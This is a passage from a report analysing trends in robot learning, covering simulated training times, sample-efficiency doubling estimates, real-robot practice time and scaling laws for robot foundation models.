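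The teams disagree about how many updates are best. Kim and colleagues found that fewer updates per transition made training faster, while Seo and colleagues found that more updates per simulation step usually did. Both can be right, because extra updates add little training time when the simulator is slow and the learning algorithm would otherwise wait for new data. Researchers also haven't settled which algorithm is best. In *FastDSAC*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider FastTD3 and similar methods more reliable than FlashSAC for the most complex humanoid tasks. Their own algorithm reached final scores 1.8 and 3.5 times as high as FastTD3's on two hard tests, but these scores don't measure training time.

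### Training times for walking, 2019 to 2026

The table also includes a result from Huang, Li and colleagues (2026). In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning*, they trained a Booster T1 humanoid with a tuned version of SAC, the off-policy algorithm that FastSAC and FlashSAC build on.

| Date | Source | Robot and task | Hardware | Algorithm | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
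| Jan 2019 | Hwangbo and colleagues | ANYmal, flat ground | PC with one graphics card | TRPO (a forerunner of PPO) | 4 hours |
| Sept 2021 | Rudin and colleagues | ANYmal, flat ground | One workstation graphics card | PPO | Under 4 minutes |
| Sept 2021 | Rudin and colleagues | ANYmal, stairs, slopes and obstacles | One RTX A6000 | PPO | Under 20 minutes |
| May 2025 | Seo and colleagues | Simulated humanoid, range of HumanoidBench tasks | One A100 | FastTD3 | Under 3 hours |
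| Dec 2025 | Seo and colleagues | Unitree G1 and Booster T1 humanoids, mixed flat and rough ground | One RTX 4090 | FastSAC, FastTD3 | 15 minutes |
| 2026 | Huang and colleagues | Booster T1, walking | One RTX 4090 | SAC, tuned | About 30 minutes |
| May 2026 | Kim and colleagues | Unitree G1, flat ground | One card, RTX 5090 or A100 (unclear) | FlashSAC | About 20 minutes |
| May 2026 | Kim and colleagues | Unitree G1, flat ground | As above | PPO | About 3 hours |
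| May 2026 | Kim and colleagues | Unitree G1, stairs, without cameras | One A100 | FlashSAC | About 4 hours |
| May 2026 | Kim and colleagues | Unitree G1, stairs, without cameras | Not stated separately | PPO | Nearly 20 hours |

These times do not form a single trend. Between January 2019 and September 2021, the training time for ANYmal on flat ground fell from four hours to four minutes, a factor of 60 in 32 months, or a halving every 5.4 months. No later entry beats four minutes, although training would have taken less than a second by 2026 if that rate had continued.

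One reason is that the tests used different robots. ANYmal has four legs and 12 motorised joints, while the G1 in Kim and colleagues' tests has two legs and 29 joints. PPO took 45 times as long to train the G1 in 2026 as ANYmal in 2021, both on flat ground. The goals also differed, as Rudin and colleagues wanted a record time and made clear that they were not after the most robust policy. They list earlier ANYmal policies for rough ground that took between 12 and 120 hours to train, and describe the 120-hour policy as outstandingly robust in adverse conditions.

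### Gains from chips, simulators and algorithms

In one of a few experiments that changed a single factor at a time, Rudin and colleagues varied only the number of simulated robots on the same graphics card. Increasing it from 128, typical of programs that ran on the main processor, to about 4,000 gave close to the full thirtyfold speed-up. This was a one-off gain, because the same increase can't be repeated on a later card.

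Better programming produces smaller speedups. Seo and colleagues made FastTD3 training up to 70% faster on the same A100 GPU by using lower-precision numbers and compiling the code.

Tuning can matter more than the code or several years of better chips. Huang and colleagues spent about ten hours searching for better settings on one RTX 4090, which cut the T1's training time from about seven hours to half an hour. This 14-fold gain required no change of chip, simulator or basic algorithm, but the half hour doesn't include the ten-hour search.

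The comparison between FlashSAC and PPO on the G1 comes closest to isolating the effect of the algorithm. FlashSAC trained about nine times faster on flat ground and five times faster on stairs. Kim and colleagues write that both algorithms used the same rewards, but the weights they list differ. PPO, for example, received a penalty of 200 for falling, and FlashSAC received none. Adjusting the weights for each algorithm is reasonable, because when Seo and colleagues trained FastTD3 with rewards designed for PPO, the robot flailed its arms, and PPO with FastTD3's rewards walked too slowly. But it means the ninefold figure reflects the rewards as well as the algorithms. On simpler robots, such as four-legged ones, FlashSAC was only slightly better than PPO.

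None of these teams repeated a training run on both an old and a new chip, so it is unknown how much of the speedup came from the chips. If chip speed had grown by 49% a year, Epoch AI's rate for performance per dollar, it would have risen about sixfold between September 2021 and May 2026.

Shorter runs also save less working time than the table suggests. Hwangbo and colleagues estimate that an experienced person needed about two days to design and adjust the rewards for walking, and about a week for getting up. Faster training helps because each adjustment requires a new run, but someone still has to watch the robot and decide what to change. Once a run takes 15 minutes, that work probably takes up most of the remaining time.

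### The Genesis speed claim

In December 2024, researchers released Genesis, a free simulator for training robots. The Decoder's *"Genesis" speeds up AI robot training with simulations 430,000x faster than reality* reported up to 43 million frames per second in simple simulations. At that speed, an hour of computing would give a robot 49 years of simulated practice.

The figure of 430,000 times real time is a total for all the robots simulated on the card. If 10,000 robot arms run side by side, each moves at only 43 times real time. Adding up the copies is reasonable for reinforcement learning, which can use all their experience. The figure of 2,500 for ANYmal is also a total. What the arms were doing matters more to interpreting the 430,000 figure than the fact that it is a total.

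Stone Tao, lead author of the competing simulator ManiSkill3, criticised the claim on his blog. In a reply on the forum Hacker News, he said he was fairly sure that the developers had run the same scenes in each simulator, but he considered the scenes useless as a test because the arm touched nothing and moved no objects, and the simulation was not very accurate. He wrote that the speed would "drop significantly" in training for an actual task. Genesis's developers also published speed tests in which an arm grasps balls and cubes and shakes them, along with the code to repeat the tests.

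Tao has a competing product, but the ANYmal figures support his point. Rudin and colleagues' training ran at about 2,500 times real time, about 170 times slower than the speed claimed for Genesis. They used an older graphics card and a different robot, but their figure covers everything that training requires, including ground contact, rewards and network updates. A faster simulator shortens only part of training. Updating the networks took the same time however many robots they simulated.

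### Contact, soft objects and varied scenes

For walking, the measured gap between simulation and reality is small. ANYmal's top speed was 1.58 metres per second in simulation and 1.5 on the real robot, about 5% lower. At ordinary speeds, its average speed was off target by 1.1% in simulation and 2.2% on the real robot. The real robot also got up from all nine positions in which Hwangbo and colleagues placed it.

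The gap between simulation and reality widens when the robot has to sense its surroundings. In simulation, Rudin and colleagues' policy climbed 20-centimetre steps almost every time. The real ANYmal had to map the ground from laser measurements, and errors in the map made the robot less reliable, so the team limited its speed to 0.6 metres per second. They showed it climbing stairs on video but gave no success rate. Kim and colleagues also gave no success rate for the G1, which managed real stairs of a size it had not trained on.

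Contact is difficult to simulate for a more basic reason. Huang and colleagues explain that a robot's design determines the effects of its own weight and motion, but not the forces where it touches something or the losses to friction. They trained a network to estimate those forces and losses. A walking robot mostly touches the ground with its feet, so Rudin and colleagues could speed up their simulator by ignoring contact on most other parts of the body. A hand turning a cup touches it with several fingers at once, and each finger may grip or slip.

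Policies for robot hands have also taken far longer to train. OpenAI trained its block-turning policy for up to 14 days and its Rubik's cube policy for several months. Turning a cube in a robot hand is among the tasks where FlashSAC improved most on PPO, but Kim and colleagues tested this only in simulation, and their physical tests were all of walking. None of the teams in the table measured how much less successful policies are with real hands or cloth than with simulated ones. The 5% gap for ANYmal's top speed can't be used to estimate the loss on those tasks.

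Soft objects and realistic scenes also reduce the speed advantage. A simulator can treat a cup as one rigid body, but it must track many points on a shirt because the fabric can fold against itself. If the robot uses cameras, the simulator must also draw every image. For tests with images, Kim and colleagues went from 1,024 simulated robots to one, and the images were only 84 pixels wide and showed simple figures rather than anything as complex as a cluttered kitchen.

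Genesis AI, the company behind Genesis, now puts more emphasis on accuracy. In *The role of simulation in scalable robotics*, it claims that simulation has made testing policies about a hundred times faster. It also acknowledges that simulated and real results match only after engineers tune every layer, from motor control to physics and rendering. Faster chips shorten the test runs, but engineers still have to find out why the real robot behaves differently from the simulated one.

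## How much practice a robot needs to learn a skill

Sample efficiency measures how little practice a learning algorithm needs. A simulator that runs 2,500 times faster than real time gives a robot more practice per hour, but it may not reduce the amount of practice the robot needs. That amount matters a lot on a physical robot, because a real arm can't get through a month of attempts in twenty minutes and every attempt wears the hardware.

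Algorithms that train quickly often use samples inefficiently. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor–Critic Agents* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2025) points out that FastTD3, which trains simulated humanoids within hours, needs far more interactions than slower methods to reach similar performance. It adds that algorithms that need a lot of data rarely transfer well to the real world. ANYmal is a counterexample, since the real robot walked using policies trained with PPO, which also needs a lot of data. A better reason to care about sample efficiency is that engineers can't yet simulate some tasks, such as handling cloth, well enough, so robots have to practise them in the real world.

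### Dorner's measurement

The main attempt to measure a trend in sample efficiency is Florian Dorner's *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021). It compares how many samples successive algorithms needed to reach a fixed score on a given task. On this measure, an algorithm that needs half as many samples is twice as efficient. Comparing scores after a fixed number of samples would be harder to interpret, because twice as many points in a video game may not mean twice the skill.

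Dorner collected training curves, which plot score against samples, from published papers instead of rerunning the algorithms, and read off where each curve first crossed the chosen score. The tasks came from three collections. The first was 57 Atari video games. He converted each game's score to a scale on which random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%, then took the median across the games. The second was state-based control, in which the policy receives the exact positions and speeds of a simulated body as numbers. The third was pixel-based control, in which the policy works from images of the simulated body.

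At each publication date, Dorner noted the fewest samples any algorithm had needed up to then, and fitted an exponential to these record values. A paper that didn't beat the record still added a point, so long periods without improvement lowered the fitted rate.

| Tasks | Doubling time of sample efficiency | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, median of 57 games | 10 to 18 months | not given |
| State-based control | 5 to 24 months | 11 months |
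| Pixel-based control | 4 to 9 months | 5 months |

The estimates differ widely even for a single simulated body. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the doubling time is 24 months at a score of 1,000 and 8 months at a score of 3,000. The fitting method also matters when records are rare. At the performance level of C51, an Atari algorithm from 2017, Dorner gets 18 months with his main method, 1.2 months if he fits only the record-breaking results, and 43 months if he weights every day up to August 2020 equally. The record at that level had changed only once in three years, which is too little data to fit any curve.

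Part of the progress in published curves may also come from later researchers trying harder to use fewer samples. Simulators produce samples so easily that the designers of early algorithms had little reason to limit them. Dorner thinks this shift has arguably happened, although his trend lines fit the early results better than a large effect would suggest.

### How algorithms learn from fewer samples

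Off-policy algorithms, which reuse stored experience, achieved almost all the records in Dorner's data. One common improvement corrects these algorithms' tendency to overestimate the value of actions. The algorithm looks for the action with the highest estimated future reward, but the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Adding a second network reduces this bias, because one network can choose the action while the other estimates its value. Other improvements made the policy explore more widely, so the stored experience was more varied.

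Another group of algorithms learns a model of the environment and tries out actions in it. A recent example is EfficientTDMPC, which Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Efficient TDMPC*. It condenses each observation into a list of numbers, z. One network predicts the next z from the current z and an action, and another predicts the reward. To choose an action, the planner considers 512 possible sequences of six actions and rates each by

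Σ γ^u · r_u + γ^H · V(z_H)

The sum runs over the H steps of the plan, r_u is the predicted reward at step u, V estimates the total reward after the plan ends, and γ discounts later rewards as before. The planner improves the best action sequences over several rounds, carries out only the first action, and then plans again.

Such a planner tends to choose action sequences whose results the model overestimates. Evers and colleagues reduce the problem by averaging the predictions of four networks and averaging over plans of one to six steps. Their algorithm matched the final score of its predecessor, BMPC, with 57% fewer simulator steps. Training time per 100,000 decisions rose only from 45 to 47 minutes, because they did less planning elsewhere.

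A policy that learns from images must first learn to recognize what they show, which is slow with rewards alone. Researchers therefore also train the network on auxiliary objectives, which are tasks that need no reward, such as reconstructing the image, predicting its own representation of the next image, or producing similar outputs for two slightly shifted copies of the same image.

Adjusting an existing algorithm can also save many samples. In 2019, researchers retuned Rainbow, a 2017 algorithm for playing Atari games, and made it more than ten times as sample-efficient, mainly by updating its network more often for each new sample. One version used 32 times as much computing per sample. Dorner expects diminishing returns from tuning, and settings that work for one task often fail on another.

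The Atari algorithms that Dorner compared mostly used networks of the same size. Later researchers got gains from larger networks, but only with additional safeguards. BBF, an Atari algorithm from 2023, combines a large network with safeguards such as periodically resetting part of it. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) made BBF's network five times as wide without adding safeguards. Its score fell from 0.84 to 0.72 of the human level, and training took 14 times as much computing. They then trained five BBF networks of the original size and averaged their estimates, which scored 0.96 and took about eight times as much computing as the original BBF.

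Algorithms can sometimes learn from fewer samples without using more computing. *V-Simba* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) redesigned the network that most image-based control algorithms use, adding layers that keep its internal signals at a stable size. The new network matched or beat earlier methods on 29 tasks. It has 5 million parameters instead of 7.2 million and trains slightly faster.

### More samples, a standstill and a rush

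Atari scores improved faster than sample efficiency because researchers also used more samples. After 2015, the largest number of frames used to train on a single game rose from 200 million to 90 billion, doubling about every seven months. At 60 frames a second, that is an increase from 38.6 days of play to 47.6 years. (Dorner's text gives the first figure as 38.6 hours, which must be a slip.)

The best median score doubled every 12 months when algorithms could use any number of frames, and every 23 months when they were limited to 200 million. Dorner concluded from these rates that about half the progress came from using more samples. The other half came from better algorithms and from more computing, in the form of larger networks or more passes over the same samples. Both rates rest on few data points, so the split is rough. Still, judging algorithms by their scores alone would have made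 them seem to improve about twice as fast as they did.

Progress was also uneven, with sample efficiency on Atari hardly improving in 2016. Dorner suggests that researchers had used up the easy improvements in 2015 and had to wait for a new idea. That idea was distributional methods, which arrived in 2017. An ordinary critic predicts the average future reward of an action, so it can't distinguish a guaranteed 50 points from an even chance of 0 or 100. A distributional critic predicts how likely each outcome is, which gives the network more to learn from. Within about a year, researchers had refined the method and combined it with older improvements to build the Rainbow agent.

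After mid-2018, the leading algorithms relied much less on distributional methods, and the record for sample efficiency on all 57 games did not improve again before Dorner's data end in 2020. His doubling time of 11 months at the performance level of DQN, the first algorithm in his Atari series, therefore averages periods of rapid progress with periods of none, and would have been a poor guide to progress in any particular year.

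### Walker Walk from a single sample

In Walker Walk, a simulated figure with two legs and six motors has to walk forward. It can earn up to one point at each of 1,000 time steps, so a score of 400 is well short of good walking. Dorner estimated that the number of samples needed to learn this from images halved every 5 months according to his text, or every 4.5 months according to his detailed results. If the trend continued, he calculated, the figure would learn to score 400 from a single sample within six and a half years. He considered this almost certainly impossible and expected the trend to break down soon.

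The calculation implies a starting point of about 50,000 samples in August 2020, because six and a half years at five months per doubling is 15.6 doublings. By June 2026, 70 months later, the trend would have given 14 doublings, or a 16,000-fold gain, so about three samples should have been enough. That is too few to learn what each of the six motors does. A policy that had practised elsewhere might succeed with no new samples, but then the count would leave out its earlier practice.

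Recent papers still plan for thousands of samples or more:

- *EfficientZero V2* (2024) presents an algorithm for learning from little data, including from images. Its tests allow between 50,000 and 200,000 interactions, at a time when the trend for Walker Walk had fallen to about 130.
- *Self-Predictive Dynamics for Generalization of Vision-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the DeepMind Control Suite, the collection that includes Walker Walk. Its algorithm gathers 1,000 observations with random actions before it starts to learn. By June 2025 the trend required about 16.
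- *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) trains on Walker Walk itself, from images, for a million steps. It tests the policy only once every 10,000 steps.

These schedules show that actual practice is far behind the extrapolation. An algorithm that starts with 1,000 random observations can be at most 50 times as sample-efficient as the 2020 starting point, while extrapolating the trend gives a gain of about 3,100 times by mid-2025. The schedules can't provide a new doubling time for the task because they don't show exactly when each policy would first have scored 400.

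Papers also count samples differently. Many algorithms repeat each chosen action for two steps, so an episode of 1,000 steps contains 500 decisions. Some papers count steps and others count decisions. Mixing the two counts would create a false twofold gain or hide a real one, and a twofold gain takes five months on Dorner's trend.

### Simulated dogs and humanoids

Once an algorithm can learn a task from few samples, there is little room to reduce the number further. Researchers have therefore turned to bodies that are harder to control, where the gains have continued. *WIMLE* (2026) lists the scores of eight algorithms on simulated dogs and humanoids after 100,000, 200,000, 500,000 and one million steps. These scores make it possible to repeat Dorner's kind of comparison for state-based control.

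TD-MPC2, an algorithm from October 2023, scored 0.527 out of 1 after a million steps. The table shows estimates of how many steps later algorithms needed to reach the same score, based on straight lines between the listed values.

| Algorithm | First published | Steps to a score of 0.527 |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | October 2023 | 1,000,000 |
| BRO | May 2024 | about 670,000 |
| SimBa | October 2024 | about 495,000 |
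| MR.Q | January 2025 | about 480,000 |
| SimBaV2 | February 2025 | about 445,000 |
| WIMLE | February 2026 | 300,000 |

An exponential fitted to these six points has a doubling time of about 16 months. That is longer than Dorner's average of 11 months for state-based control, but within his range. The result depends on the chosen score, as it did for Hopper. At a score of 0.8, which BRO reached after about 940,000 steps and WIMLE after 500,000, the doubling time is about 23 months.

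The comparison in Evers and colleagues suggests a faster rate. Their algorithm used 57% fewer steps, a 2.3-fold gain, and their paper came about 14 months after the first version of BMPC, so the doubling time would be about a year. In both cases, the researchers compared their own new algorithm with older ones, which tends to make the latest result look better. Neither test involved physical robots. Still, the results suggest that Dorner's trend for state-based control has slowed only moderately, if at all, while his trend for Walker Walk reached a limit.

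### Atari with two hours of play

In a test called Atari 100k, an algorithm gets 100,000 interactions with each of 26 games. Each interaction lasts four frames, so the algorithm gets 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play, per game.

Progress on the test was very fast at first. In late 2021 EfficientZero, an algorithm that learns a model of each game and plans with it, came close to the performance that DQN had needed 200 million frames to reach. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), which introduced EfficientZero, reports that the algorithm used 500 times less data than DQN. DQN dates from February 2015, so sample efficiency had doubled about every nine months, slightly faster than Dorner's estimate of 11 months. The comparison is inexact because EfficientZero played 26 games and Dorner used 57.

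Scores in the table are percentages of the human level. The last column gives the interquartile mean, an average that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

| Algorithm | Year | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 33 | 13 | – |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 194 | 109 | – |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 112 or 125 | 49 | – |
| BBF | 2023 | 225 | 92 | 105 |
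| DIAMOND | 2024 | 146 | 37 | – |
| EMERALD | 2025 | 134 | 51 | – |
| DyMoDreamer | 2025 | 157 | 71 | – |
| NASDAQ | 2026 | – | 34 | – |
| MeanQ-BBF | 2026 | – | – | 96 |

EfficientZero's scores come from *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* and BBF's from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026). *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) is the source for SimPLe, DIAMOND, EMERALD and the lower DreamerV3 mean. The higher DreamerV3 mean and DyMoDreamer's scores come from *DyMoDreamer* (2025). The last two rows come from *NASDAQ* (2026) and from Feigenbaum and colleagues, who call their group of five networks MeanQ-BBF.

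Between SimPLe and EfficientZero, the median score rose more than eightfold in 32 months. At that rate it would have reached nearly 6,000% by November 2026, above the 4,400% that corresponds to human world records. No later algorithm in the table has matched EfficientZero's 109%. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* names EfficientZero V2, from 2024, as the record holder, so progress did not stop entirely. The 2026 result for MeanQ-BBF is below BBF's score from three years earlier. But Feigenbaum and colleagues had limited computing and made only two updates per interaction, whereas BBF does best with eight. Under equal conditions, their method beat BBF.

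Some of these algorithms were not meant to break the record. Several designers compared theirs only with other algorithms that learn a model of the game, or wanted one method that also works outside Atari. That explains some of the low scores in the table, but not why the best scores have improved so little.

If sample efficiency had kept doubling every 11 months from DQN onwards, an algorithm in November 2026 would have needed only about 7,000 interactions, or eight minutes of play, to match DQN. Atari 100k can't test this directly because it gives every algorithm the same 100,000 interactions, or about two hours of play. But an algorithm that learned so quickly should score far higher in that time than the algorithms in the table.

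A test closer to Dorner's original also suggests slower progress. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, matched Rainbow's performance with a tenth of the data. If they were the first to do so, sample efficiency at that level doubled about every 31 months between late 2017 and mid-2026. Other algorithms may have done it earlier, so the true doubling time could be shorter. Pan and Schölkopf also departed from Dorner's protocol by using 47 games, excluding those that require difficult exploration, and having the simulator randomly repeat some of the player's actions.

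The fast progress on Atari 100k was probably temporary. Dorner noticed that researchers were paying new attention to training with few samples in 2019, and that two of that year's best results came from retuning Rainbow. After researchers had made the gains available from tuning, planning and larger networks, further improvement was slower and took more resources.

### Practice on physical robots

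Dorner did not measure progress on physical robots because hardly any comparable results existed. Several groups had proposed standard tests, but other laboratories rarely used them. For example, 31 papers had cited a robot benchmark from 2018, but only one of them reported a result on it. Individual experiments do show that robots can now learn some skills from a few minutes or hours of real-world practice.

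In *QT-Opt* (2018), Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues had seven robot arms make about 580,000 attempts to lift objects out of bins over four months. The arms started with a simple hand-written routine that succeeded 15% to 30% of the time. An off-policy algorithm learned from all the stored attempts, and the final policy succeeded in 96% of its attempts to pick up new objects.

Walking took much less practice. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Wu, Escontrela and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour, using a learned model of its movements. In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), Smith, Kostrikov and Levine taught the same type of robot to walk in about 20 minutes without a learned model. Their algorithm updated its networks many times for each new sample and used normalisation to keep the critic stable, much like the methods that succeeded on simulated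 tasks. ANYmal's policy for stairs and obstacles had used 34 days of simulated walking, about 2,400 times as much as those 20 minutes, though for a harder task.

Robots learning precise manipulation usually start from demonstrations. *SERL* (2024), by Luo, Hu and colleagues, put 20 demonstrations of each task into the replay buffer and then let the robot practise. In HIL-SERL, a successor from later in 2024, a person also takes over when the robot is about to make a mistake. The algorithm learns from these corrections, and the robot needs fewer of them as it improves. On average, HIL-SERL's policies succeeded about twice as often as policies trained by imitation.

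| Date | Method | Task | Robot time | Demonstrations | Human corrections | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | QT-Opt | Lifting unfamiliar objects from a bin | About 800 robot-hours | None | None | 96% |
| June 2022 | DayDreamer | Rolling over, standing up and walking | About 1 hour | None | None | Learned to walk; no comparable rate |
| August 2022 | A Walk in the Park | Walking | About 20 minutes | None | None | Learned to walk; no comparable rate |
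| January 2024 | SERL | Inserting a circuit board, routing a cable, moving objects | 25 to 50 minutes per task | 20 per task | None | Near 100% |
| October 2024 | HIL-SERL | Computer assembly, other precise or fast tasks | 1 to 2.5 hours for most tasks | 20 to 30 per task | Frequent at first, then few | Near 100% |
| November 2025 | Recap | Making espresso, folding laundry, assembling boxes | Counted in attempts, not hours | Yes, plus broad earlier training | Yes | Above 90% on most tasks |

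Physical Intelligence, a company that develops robot foundation models, introduced a training method called Recap in its 2025 paper *A VLA That Learns From Experience*. The company first trained a model on demonstrations, then let robots attempt the tasks while people corrected some of their mistakes. A second network learned to predict how long a robot would take to finish from any point in a task. If an action brought the robot closer to finishing than predicted, the company labeled it "good". The model trained on both good and bad actions, and the robot then ran it with the label set to "good". One robot trained this way made espresso drinks for 13 hours. On the hardest tasks, Recap more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

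In *RL Token* (2026), Physical Intelligence used less practice to refine particular movements, such as plugging in an Ethernet cable. It kept the large model and trained a small network to adjust the model's actions. After a few minutes to a few hours of practice, the robots did the hardest part of a task up to three times as fast.

These results don't give a reliable doubling time for learning speed. QT-Opt took 800 hours of practice in 2018 and SERL about 40 minutes in early 2024, a 1,200-fold reduction that amounts to a doubling in speed about every six and a half months. But QT-Opt learned without demonstrations to pick up many kinds of unfamiliar objects, while SERL learned one narrow task at a time, with 20 demonstrations of each. HIL-SERL then took longer than SERL because its tasks were harder. The two walking experiments are more alike, but they appeared only two months apart, and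 fitting a trend to them would give a doubling time of little more than a month.

The experiments therefore don't support any doubling time for how efficiently physical robots learn from practice, but they do show that reinforcement learning on real hardware became practical for some tasks between 2018 and 2024. Part of the reduction in practice time came from better algorithms, and part came from human help and earlier training, which don't count as practice time. The practice time also covers only the final run, not the attempts engineers needed to find good settings. Dorner makes the same point about simulated training, though he adds that engineers might find settings for real robots in a simulator.

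To measure a trend, laboratories would have to repeat the same task on the same kind of robot, to the same success rate and with the same amount of human help. *Physical Atari* (2026) proposes a shared platform for real-time reinforcement learning on robots, which could make such comparisons possible. Earlier robot benchmarks were also meant to allow such comparisons, but too few laboratories used them.

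## What more robot data and larger models buy

A robot that practises on its own hardware usually learns one task at a time. Robot foundation models learn mostly from recordings, and since 2025 companies have collected hundreds of thousands of hours of them. Researchers use scaling laws to estimate how much a larger collection should help. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates error to data, model size or training compute.

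### From growth in data to fewer errors

The usual formula for data is

error = k·D^(−α)

The error is the share of attempts that fail, and D is the amount of training data. The constant k depends on the task and on the unit of D, such as hours or demonstrations. The exponent α sets how steeply the error falls as the data grow.

Suppose the data double every T months. After t months, the starting amount D0 has grown to D0·2^(t/T), and putting this into the formula gives

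error = k·D0^(−α)·2^(−αt/T)

The last factor equals one half when αt/T = 1, so the error halves every T/α months. If data double every 12 months and α is 0.3, the error halves every 40 months.

With the same numbers, raising the success rate from 90% to 99.9% means cutting the error rate a hundredfold, which takes 4.6 million times as much data and 22 years.

Even this may be too optimistic, because more data won't fix some errors, such as those caused by a gripper too weak to open a jar. Researchers account for these errors by adding a constant, called an error floor, to the formula. Only the error above the floor keeps halving. If a robot fails 20% of the time and the floor is 5%, its failure rate falls to 12.5% after 40 months and 8.75% after 80.

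Many published scaling laws also describe prediction error rather than failed attempts. Prediction error is the gap between predicted and recorded actions, and it can be calculated without running a robot. A steady fall in prediction error need not produce a steady rise in success. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the robot has a 10% chance of failing at each. It completes the task 12% of the time. Halving the risk per step raises that to 36%, and halving it again raises it to 60%. If the risk keeps halving at a steady rate, success climbs quickly for a while and then levels off.

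### A meta-analysis of 327 papers

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, searched 327 papers for experiments in which researchers had varied data, model size or compute and reported success rates. Only 13% of the papers contained any. To each experiment with at least three data points, Sartor and Thompson fitted

error = (A/D)^α + E

where A is a constant and E is the floor. The exponents for data averaged 0.276 over 131 experiments, with a median of 0.217. At the median, halving the error above the floor takes 24 times as much data.

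The exponent was much higher for tasks that resembled the training data (0.389 on average) than for unfamiliar ones (0.155). This matters for the claim that robots learn ever faster, because a household robot constantly encounters unfamiliar objects. The exponent averaged 0.357 in experiments on physical robots and 0.262 in those on simulated robots.

Sartor and Thompson were right not to merge the papers into one curve. If laboratories with more data also attempt harder tasks, a merged curve could show error rising with data even though every robot improved. But the average of their exponents doesn't predict how average error falls. If two tasks start with the same error and have exponents of 0.389 and 0.155, a 10,000-fold increase in data reduces their average error to 13% of its initial value, whereas the mean of the two exponents predicts 8%. The gap arises because the task with the smaller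 exponent improves more slowly and accounts for most of the remaining error.

The individual fits are also weak. A formula with three adjustable constants can often pass exactly through three points, so Sartor and Thompson's power laws would be expected to fit better than straight lines, which have only two constants. The typical experiment covered a tenfold range of data, but halving the error at the median exponent takes more than a twentyfold increase. The experiments also aren't independent, since all the data experiments they found, including those too small to fit, came from 26 papers. The 95% interval for the average exponent, 0.236 to 0.317, is therefore probably too narrow. The average also excludes experiments with exponents outside 0 to 1, including any in which more data made the robot worse.

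Sartor and Thompson conclude that robots improve faster with scale than language models do. They list scaling exponents of 0.05 to 0.095 for language and 0.10 to 0.24 for images and video. Their averages for robots are 0.246 for model size and 0.141 for compute, which are close to those for images, though the compute figure comes from a single paper.

The comparison with language is doubtful, because the language exponents describe how well a model predicts the next word rather than how often it fails at a task. The language formulas also omit a floor, the error that would remain however much the data or model grew. Adding one usually makes the exponent larger, because the same improvement is then a larger share of the error above the floor.

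### New places and repeated demonstrations

A controlled experiment shows more clearly which data help. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected over 40,000 demonstrations in many places, using a hand-held gripper with a camera. They trained policies on different portions of the data and ran more than 15,000 tests on a real robot arm, always in places or with objects absent from the policy's training data. The testers scored each step of a task without knowing which policy was running.

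One task was to pick up a bottle, pour from it into a mug and set it on a coaster, though the cap stayed on during the tests. The other was to place a computer mouse on its pad. The pouring policy scored 0.63 out of 1 with about 900 demonstrations from eight places, each with its own object, and 0.84 with about 900 from 32 places. For the mouse, the score rose from 0.56 to 0.87.

More demonstrations with the same objects and places helped only up to a point. In a test with 64 objects in 16 places, Lin and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from 800 to 6,400. The pouring score fell from 0.78 to 0.73 and the mouse score from 0.66 to 0.63.

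The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law as the number of places or objects grew, with exponents between 0.446 and 0.844. For the mouse task, the exponent calculated from the published scores is 0.68. From this, Lin and colleagues predicted that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places with an object each, 37 times as many as they used. They did not test the prediction, and the curve fits loosely. It implies a shortfall of 1.26 for a single place, although the largest possible is 1.

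The table converts the measured exponents into halving times, assuming that data double every 12 months.

| Measurement | α | Data needed to halve the error | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sartor and Thompson, mean | 0.276 | 12 times | 43 months |
| Same, median | 0.217 | 24 times | 55 months |
| Same, familiar tasks | 0.389 | 6 times | 31 months |
| Same, unfamiliar tasks | 0.155 | 88 times | 77 months |
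| Same, physical robots | 0.357 | 7 times | 34 months |
| Lin and colleagues, lowest | 0.446 | 4.7 times | 27 months |
| Same, highest | 0.844 | 2.3 times | 14 months |

In the last two rows, which look encouraging, D counts places and objects. A company that doubles its hours of data by filming the same kitchens again therefore can't expect a halving time of 14 or 27 months.

For simple tasks, a modest variety of data may be enough. Lin and colleagues recommend collecting data in 32 places, with one object in each place and 50 demonstrations with each object. In one afternoon, four people collected such data for two further tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Across all four tasks, the policies succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of attempts in new places.

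Enlarging the part of the policy that interprets images raised the pouring score from 0.66 to 0.90, provided that part had already been trained on ordinary pictures. Enlarging the part that generates movements brought no consistent gain, as the score rose from 0.88 to 0.90 and then fell to 0.83.

The same experiment shows that a model with lower prediction error can perform worse on a real robot. Lin and colleagues adapted the image network in two ways, adjusting either all its parameters or only a small added set. Adjusting only the added set gave a lower prediction error (0.0049 against 0.006) but also a lower score on the real robot (0.72 against 0.90).

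### GEN-0 and GEN-1

In November 2025, Generalist AI reported a power law based on 270,000 hours of robot data. It trained copies of its GEN-0 model on different portions of the data, then trained every copy further on the same 16 sets of tasks, from building with Lego to packing fast food. More initial data lowered the prediction error on all 16 sets. Success rates on physical robots also rose in blind comparisons.

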